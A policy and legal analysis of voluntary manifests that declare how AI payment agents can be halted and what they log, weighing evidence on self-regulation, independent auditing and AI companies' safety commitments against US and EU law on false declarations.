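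In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which ones kept their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, but less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

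These findings are compatible. A company that expects regular inspections has a lasting reason to behave well, but one that signs a commitment to escape an immediate penalty may lose interest once the threat passes. Routine inspection of all payment agents would probably help the tiler more than a letter threatening to fine Marlow unless it published a manifest. Marlow could comply with the letter by copying a sample.

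Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. Self-regulation therefore helped least where improvement was most needed, and they conclude that it can't replace traditional enforcement. The facilities they studied were already under a binding law, so commitments made where no law applies may well be even weaker.

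### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most successful programmes include outside checks, but these can fail if the company being checked controls the checker. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Some plants paid less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that auditors did not always take them.

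Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two regions that had to use these private auditors and randomly chose half for a new system with four changes:

- Researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
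- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The independent measurements showed that 29% of audits under the old system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

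The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). The reductions were largest at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This matters for manifests because more truthful reports led to better conduct as well as better information.

Since Duflo and colleagues made the four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A manifest scheme that assigned auditors at random but never repeated their tests might achieve much less. The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The result therefore supports independent checking backed by law, but doesn't establish how well the same design would work in a scheme that companies can leave. In AIUC-1, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's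 old system. AIUC-1 could adopt random assignment and pay auditors from a central fund without waiting for a government, though some vendors might then go elsewhere.

### The record of AI companies' commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

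Companies did best where openness also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government. On protecting weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. But outsiders can't tell that company from one that does nothing, just as the tiler can't with Marlow.

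The White House scheme shows no clear sign of adverse selection. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, the first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. However, they did not score companies that never signed, and nobody knows what the signatories would have done without the commitments, so the scores can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour.

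The commitments from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more companies joined later. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept their promises. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted twenty signatories, eight of which had published no framework.

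Anyone could discover this failure by looking at a website, so the chance of detection was close to 100%. The main penalty was bad publicity, which evidently did not deter eight companies. The visibility that Capucci relies on for accountability does little when the penalty is close to zero.

The companies that did publish often promised very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. This is a demanding standard, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods, but a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important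 decisions like pausing development. A promise to consider something is hard to break, so vague wording protects a company much as "basic" logging protects Marlow.

Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' promises but did not assess whether the companies kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell, and that Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning outside reviews.

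A company can also change the promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI companies define safety, judge their own performance and revise their commitments without anyone else's agreement, while competition gives them a reason to weaken those commitments. *Silent Revision* (2026) looks for undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks. In one case, Anthropic removed a commitment about deleting model weights. It had announced that it was replacing some strict unilateral commitments with more realistic ones, but did not mention this one. Revising a policy can be sensible when circumstances change, but readers still need a list of what was removed, and a manifest format could require one with every new version.

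### A comparison of agents with and without manifests

None of this evidence is about agent manifests, but a trial could test them directly. A bank that lets agents pay from its customers' accounts would be well placed to run one, because it could make testing a condition of access and so include companies that don't want a manifest. The bank would invite every customer with a payment agent to publish a manifest, and would record which ones accepted. Before anyone published, testers would run the stop drill on every agent and check whether its log showed the invoices they had planted.

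These initial tests would show which companies manifests attract. If the volunteers had better controls than the companies that refused, a manifest would be a useful signal even if writing it didn't improve those controls. If the volunteers had worse controls, manifests would be attracting the wrong companies, as TRUSTe's seal did.

To learn whether publishing changes conduct, the bank would divide the volunteers at random:

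- The waiting group publishes nothing for a year.
- The publishing group publishes manifests that nobody checks.
- The checked group publishes manifests and knows that testers will compare a random fifth of them with the agents, publish the results and suspend the bank access of any agent with a false claim.

After a year, testers would repeat all the tests without warning. With about 170 companies in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of agents that stop when asked. The bank would have to tell every company about any fault found at the start, so all three groups would probably improve somewhat. The waiting group is necessary because the bank could otherwise mistake this improvement for an effect of manifests, as an observer of Responsible Care could have done while emissions were falling everywhere.

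If the publishing group improved more than the waiting group, supporters of voluntary declaration would have the evidence they now lack. If only the checked group improved more, the money would be better spent on testers than on persuading more companies to publish. The trial could not show what would happen if a law also forced unwilling companies to publish. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that companies with poor records would be the least likely to do what they had declared.

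## What the law does when a declaration is false

Publishing a manifest is voluntary, but once Marlow publishes one, the ordinary law on false statements may apply to it. If that law is strong enough, agents may not need their own disclosure law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view of AI in general. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports Ferguson saying in September 2026 that new powers might be worth considering only if product liability and consumer protection laws prove insufficient. But each of these laws protects particular people against particular falsehoods, and they often don't protect the tiler.

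### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* gives the usual definition of deception: a misrepresentation, omission or other practice that misleads a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer decides. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so an honest mistake in a manifest can count as deception.

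The closest precedents for manifests are Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, under which American companies could receive personal data from the EU. A company joined by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles. Nobody had to join, but the FTC could enforce the promises of companies that did. It brought 39 actions under Safe Harbor, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges*, and its first three under Privacy Shield were against companies that claimed to take part but had not completed the certification.

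In similar later cases, the FTC (2020) settled with two companies that had allegedly claimed falsely to participate and two that had let their certifications lapse. In another case, it sent warning letters to 13 companies that still claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, which Privacy Shield had replaced in 2016.

These cases show that a company can break the law by making a false statement about a voluntary scheme. Most of them concerned membership, which an official can check against a list in minutes. But in its case against NTT, a data storage company, the FTC (2020) alleged both that NTT's certification had lapsed in January 2018 and that NTT had failed to meet some of the scheme's requirements while it was a member. The FTC could establish within a day that Marlow doesn't hold a certificate it claims to hold, but it would have to investigate the agent to show that nobody can halt it during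 a run.

Deception law can also apply to certifiers. In 2014 the privacy seal company TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

A first case usually ends in an order to stop. A company that breaks the order can be fined for each violation, but getting money for the original deception is slow. DLA Piper (2026) explains that if one case had not settled, the FTC would have needed a final order from its own administrative proceeding and then a second action in federal court. The tiler can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states' consumer laws allow private claims.

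### The FTC's current position on AI claims

The FTC applies the same rules to AI products. In a comment on an FTC proposal, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) agreed that AI has no exemption from Section 5 and cited four recent cases about exaggerated performance claims. The agency has become more cautious about blaming developers for what their customers do, and it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. A false manifest still falls within the agency's focus, which Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes as a return to pursuing false claims by companies about their own AI products.

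One of the four cases, against Workado, is particularly relevant to careless manifests. Workado advertised its AI-text detector for general use, but according to the FTC it had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that Workado must now have and keep "competent and reliable evidence" for any accuracy claim. The order reflects a general FTC principle that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A provider that copied "mid-execution" from a sample file without testing the button could therefore be in breach even if nobody proved that the button was broken.

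The FTC also protects businesses that buy AI services, as DLA Piper concludes from a 2026 case over claims made to advertisers. It is less clear whether the FTC would protect a supplier like the tiler, who buys nothing from Marlow. There is some precedent, since Amazon paid $61.7 million in 2021 to settle FTC charges that it had misled its delivery drivers about their tips.

Ferguson has said of agents that a company can't escape responsibility by treating its software as an independent actor, and that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, a commentator, infers from the speech that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, with what permissions and limits, but the FTC has made no such rule. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the FTC began an industry-wide investigation of AI developers in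 late September, and Zweifel-Keegan writes that it covers safety controls on agents. The investigation could produce the first orders that specify what a company must be able to show about an agent.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that on 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a commitment to the government on internal controls and independent audits. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce it. That is plausible if a company advertises the commitment to customers and then ignores it, but the company could argue that a "morally binding" promise to the president was not a claim to consumers.

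Even a successful case may cost the company little. The FTC accused the start-up Air AI of misleading small businesses about what they would earn and obtained an $18 million judgment. CFO Dive reports that most of it was suspended because the operators couldn't afford it, and they will pay $50,000. Many providers of small business agents would also be unable to pay a judgment that large.

### False statements to a government buyer

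Penalties are much heavier when the customer is the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who signs a declaration without checking it may be liable.

LOGZONE, an Alabama company that managed inventory for the US Navy, had to score its own cybersecurity against a NIST standard. The scale runs from −203 to 110, and a company loses a fixed number of points for each missing control. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) reports that LOGZONE gave itself 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the government's claims. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor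 Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims were only allegations and that nobody determined liability.

LOGZONE's score was a self-declaration, like Marlow's manifest, but the contract changed its effect. LOGZONE had to give a score, the scale fixed what each point meant, and the government had a right to inspect. The false score also mattered even without a theft of data. Hogan Lovells observes that the Department of Justice bases these cases on the contract and doesn't consider a data breach necessary.

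The Act also provides rewards for insiders who report violations. In August 2026, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2.04 million over security requirements on two of its networks, without admitting liability. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) gives the whistleblower about $376,000, or 18%. The total payment is 2.1 times the restitution, well below the legal maximum. A reward of this kind could expose false manifests, because the engineer who switched off a provider's logs is the person most likely to know they are off. The process is slow, however. The Honeywell whistleblower filed the case in March 2022, more than four years before the settlement.

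The Act covers a manifest only if the manifest matters to a payment. If the provider sold its agent to a Navy depot under a contract that required the declared logging, each bill it sent while logging was off could be a false claim. A manifest that only appeared on the provider's website probably wouldn't be enough. Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's voluntary work on agents to influence procurement requirements, which would bring more declarations under the Act. The Act still wouldn't help a tiler whose customer is Marlow.

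### The secure-software attestation form

For a few years, the US government required nearly all its software suppliers to make a declaration much like a manifest. The requirement followed from the 2021 cybersecurity order that also promoted the software bill of materials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes how it was put in place. NIST wrote a framework for secure software development, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told agencies to get a statement from each supplier that it followed NIST's guidance. The cybersecurity agency CISA then designed a common form and a central place to store the answers.

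A senior person at the supplier had to sign the form, which warned that a wilfully false answer could be a crime. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to draft contract rules for machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence. This would have been close to a compulsory manifest with checks. President Trump's administration withdrew the plan later that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

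On 23 January 2026, the administration also ended the general requirement. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs. It may still use the form, and may require a software bill of materials in its contracts. For cloud services, the memorandum advises agencies to ask for a list of what is actually running, which would be a sensible requirement for AI agents too.

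In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden official called the rescission the administration's first major step back on cybersecurity. Vought's criticism has some force, since signing a form doesn't make software secure. But a supplier that signed falsely had at least given the government a specific statement to use against it. The episode also weakens the case for spreading manifests through procurement, because a single memorandum made the requirement optional.

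### Unfair commercial practices in the EU

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false or deceptive information that is likely to change a consumer's decision. It also lists practices that are always unfair, such as displaying a quality mark without authorisation or falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. Authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims, and harmed consumers have a right to remedies such as compensation.

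Under the directive's rule for voluntary codes, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks a commitment in the code that is firm and "capable of being verified". If a register of manifests required its members to keep logs for a year, a provider that advertised its membership to consumers and deleted logs after a week could break this rule. The rule would not cover a commitment to "aim for good logging".

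Since 27 September 2026, the EU has barred companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless it is based on a certification scheme or established by a public authority. A similar rule for safety badges on AI agents would still let companies publish manifests but stop them from presenting a manifest as a certificate.

These rules all protect consumers, and neither Marlow nor the tiler is acting as one. A separate directive on misleading advertising covers claims made to businesses, so Marlow or a rival firm might be able to act against the provider's advertising, depending on national procedure. Marlow's own manifest probably doesn't count as advertising to the tiler, because it doesn't promote anything Marlow is trying to sell them.

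### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for damage caused by a defect even if they were not careless. Nannini and colleagues include the directive among the laws that apply to agent providers alongside the AI Act.

It would be of little use to the tiler. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or the loss of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor does data used for professional purposes. A payment to the wrong account is a purely financial loss, and the leak of a home address is a breach of privacy. Neither is enough for a claim by itself.

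Suppose instead that the provider sells a household version of its agent, which deletes a customer's family photographs while tidying a folder. Its manifest promised that the customer could halt any deletion. The customer still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume some of the points in dispute unless the provider disproves them:

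| What has happened | What the court presumes | Only for mandatory requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect | No |
| The product breaks a legal safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Yes |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | No |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | No |
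| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | No |

Only one presumption depends on mandatory requirements, but it is the one a broken promise would most naturally fit. The promise to halt deletions was voluntary, so breaking it doesn't trigger that presumption. The AI Act's rule on stopping wouldn't help either, because it covers only high-risk systems and a household filing agent isn't one. The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets security requirements that will generally be mandatory for software products from December 2027, and breaching them could trigger the presumption.

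The manifest can still help when a court decides whether a product is defective. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product and what safety people were entitled to expect, and a declared stop function raises that expectation.

The directive mainly covers manufacturers, so it usually doesn't apply to a deployer like Marlow. The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue people who use AI carelessly, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

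### Contract and warranty

The tiler's best claim over the forged invoices may not depend on the manifest. Marlow owes the tiler for real work, and paying a fraudster doesn't normally cancel a debt to someone else. The tiler can still demand payment, leaving Marlow to recover its loss from the fraudster, the bank or the provider.

That rule has exceptions when the supplier's own carelessness helped the fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email and persuaded a buyer to send more than $700,000 to the wrong account. A US appeals court held that the loss should fall on whichever company was better placed to prevent it. Marlow's manifest could hurt its case in such a dispute, because a company that advertises payment controls can hardly argue that it had no way to check an account number.

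The manifest could be a warranty between Marlow and the provider. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most US states apply to sales of goods, a seller's factual statement becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but praise and opinion don't count. Courts disagree about how far these rules cover software used over the internet. The position is clearer for consumers in the EU, where digital products must generally have the qualities that the seller's public statements lead a buyer to expect.

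Business contracts often remove much of this protection. The provider's standard terms may cap damages at a year's fees and state that the contract is the entire agreement, which can exclude a manifest on a website. Marlow would do better to attach the manifest to the contract. It could also ask for the right to run stop drills, notice of any change to logging, and a refund if a declared control fails. Marlow could then bring its own claim under the contract, whereas under deception law it would have to wait for a public authority to act.

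The tiler can't normally enforce that contract, because the tiler isn't a party to it. To sue Marlow for misrepresentation, the tiler would usually have to prove they relied on the manifest, for instance by reading it before agreeing to send invoices to the agent. Hardly anyone reads manifests, so few suppliers could prove this.

### Four gaps in general law

The law usually doesn't punish silence. If Marlow publishes nothing, it has made no false statement, and it generally has no duty to tell suppliers how its agent works. An omission matters mainly when it makes something else the company says misleading. For example, a manifest that declares a stop button but leaves out the optional `stages` field could mislead readers if the button works only between runs. The company that published it would then face more legal risk than a competitor with no stop button and no manifest.

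Vague values are a second problem, because nobody can prove them false. TechFreedom's comment refers to "express, falsifiable" claims, the EU's rule on codes requires commitments that someone can verify, and American warranty law excludes opinion. "Basic" logging fails all of these tests. The format's designer could easily fix this by defining the term. If Capucci's README defined "basic" as recording the time, amount and recipient of every payment and keeping those records for six months, every file that used the word would contain a claim that a court could test. LOGZONE's score was useful evidence for the same reason.

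An accurate manifest can also describe an unlawful agent. Suppose that Marlow, using a format with a retention field, declares:

```json
"data_handling": {
  "stores_personal_data": true,
  "retention": "Copies of all invoices, kept indefinitely"
}
```

The agent does exactly this, so it can compare new invoices with old ones. Nobody has been deceived, so deception law does not apply. But the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for its purpose. Tax law requires Marlow to keep invoices in its accounts for some years, and checking for fraud may justify a second copy for a while. Neither justifies keeping the address and bank details of a tiler who stopped working for Marlow twenty years ago, so the practice is illegal even though the declaration is true.

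Publishing an unlawful retention period doesn't excuse it, although the disclosure would save a data protection authority some work. Readers may wrongly take a valid, signed and honest file as a sign that the agent is lawful. No format can guarantee that, but one could include a field for the legal reason for each retention period, which might prompt Marlow to notice the problem before publishing.

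Finally, liability may push companies to say less. Marlow's lawyer could advise it to replace "mid-execution" with "where practicable", or to delete the file. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies in 827 US class actions over what they had told investors, and found that the companies gave out less information after being sued. Shareholder suits are far larger than any suit a manifest is likely to cause, so the effect on manifests might be weaker. But Marlow, unlike a listed company, can stop publishing altogether.

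Documentation can protect a company as well as expose it. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* advises that disputes over agents may depend partly on the steps a developer documented taking to comply with the law. This gives a careful provider a reason to keep good records, but it can keep them private until somebody sues.

### California's SB 53 and the Texas AI law

California has made disclosure compulsory for some AI developers, so they cannot simply stay silent. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report before they release a new model. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

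The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is complying with its own framework. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which should reduce companies' temptation to say as little as possible. The exemption might not protect someone who copied a sample file without looking at the agent.

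SB 53 does less to prevent vague commitments, because each developer writes its own framework. A developer can still promise to "consider" a pause, which is a hard promise to break. California's attorney general also has to find out whether a statement is false, and outside evaluators rarely have enough access to help. Employees may be a better source, since the law protects certain staff who report dangers.

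Neither Marlow nor its provider comes near the threshold. A version for payment agents could be much shorter, since a supplier needs only a few answers, such as who can halt a run and how long the log is kept. It would need defined values and have to allow "not tested" as an answer.

Texas rewards good practice instead of compelling disclosure. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing or feedback, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

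The defence depends on what the company did, so falsely declaring that it follows NIST's framework would not be enough. The defence is a good answer to the fear that looking for faults only creates evidence for the other side. But it gives companies an incentive only where they could otherwise be liable. An invoice agent that pays the wrong account by mistake violates nothing on the Texas list, so the law gives Marlow's provider no new reason to improve its controls or to declare them.

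| Approach | Silence | Vague values | Accurate but unlawful | Pressure to say less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deception law | Mostly allowed | Hard to challenge | Not covered | Yes |
| Self-scoring in defence contracts | Not allowed | Defined scale | Missing required controls break the contract | Limited, because a score is compulsory |
| SB 53 | Not allowed for large developers | Developer chooses the wording | Left to other laws | Reduced by the good-faith exemption |
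| Texas law | Allowed | Not addressed | Listed misuses remain illegal | Reduced by the defence for self-discovered violations |

### A first case on a manifest

The dispute over general law is hard to settle because few AI cases reach a judgment. In March 2026, TechFreedom (2026) reviewed the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI and found that none appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits by a court, the Commission or its administrative judge. Settlements show what the FTC is willing to allege, but they don't establish that it could prove those allegations, and they bind only the companies that sign them.

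A useful first case would involve a specific claim that a test had shown to be false, such as that the agent can be halted during a run. The court would have to decide whether a file written for software to read is a statement to the public, and whether it was material even though few people had opened it. It might also have to decide who is liable for a claim that the provider wrote and the deployer published. If the claimant won on all these points, supporters of general law could fairly argue that a voluntary manifest is already enforceable, at least where its wording is precise. If the case failed because nobody had relied on the manifest, publication alone would have given it very little legal force.

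How other companies reacted would matter as much as the judgment. Researchers could save every public manifest before the judgment and compare each with its version a year later. If companies had corrected false entries or added test dates, liability would be improving the information. If they had replaced "mid-execution" with "where practicable", or taken their manifests down, there would be a strong argument for making a few fields compulsory.
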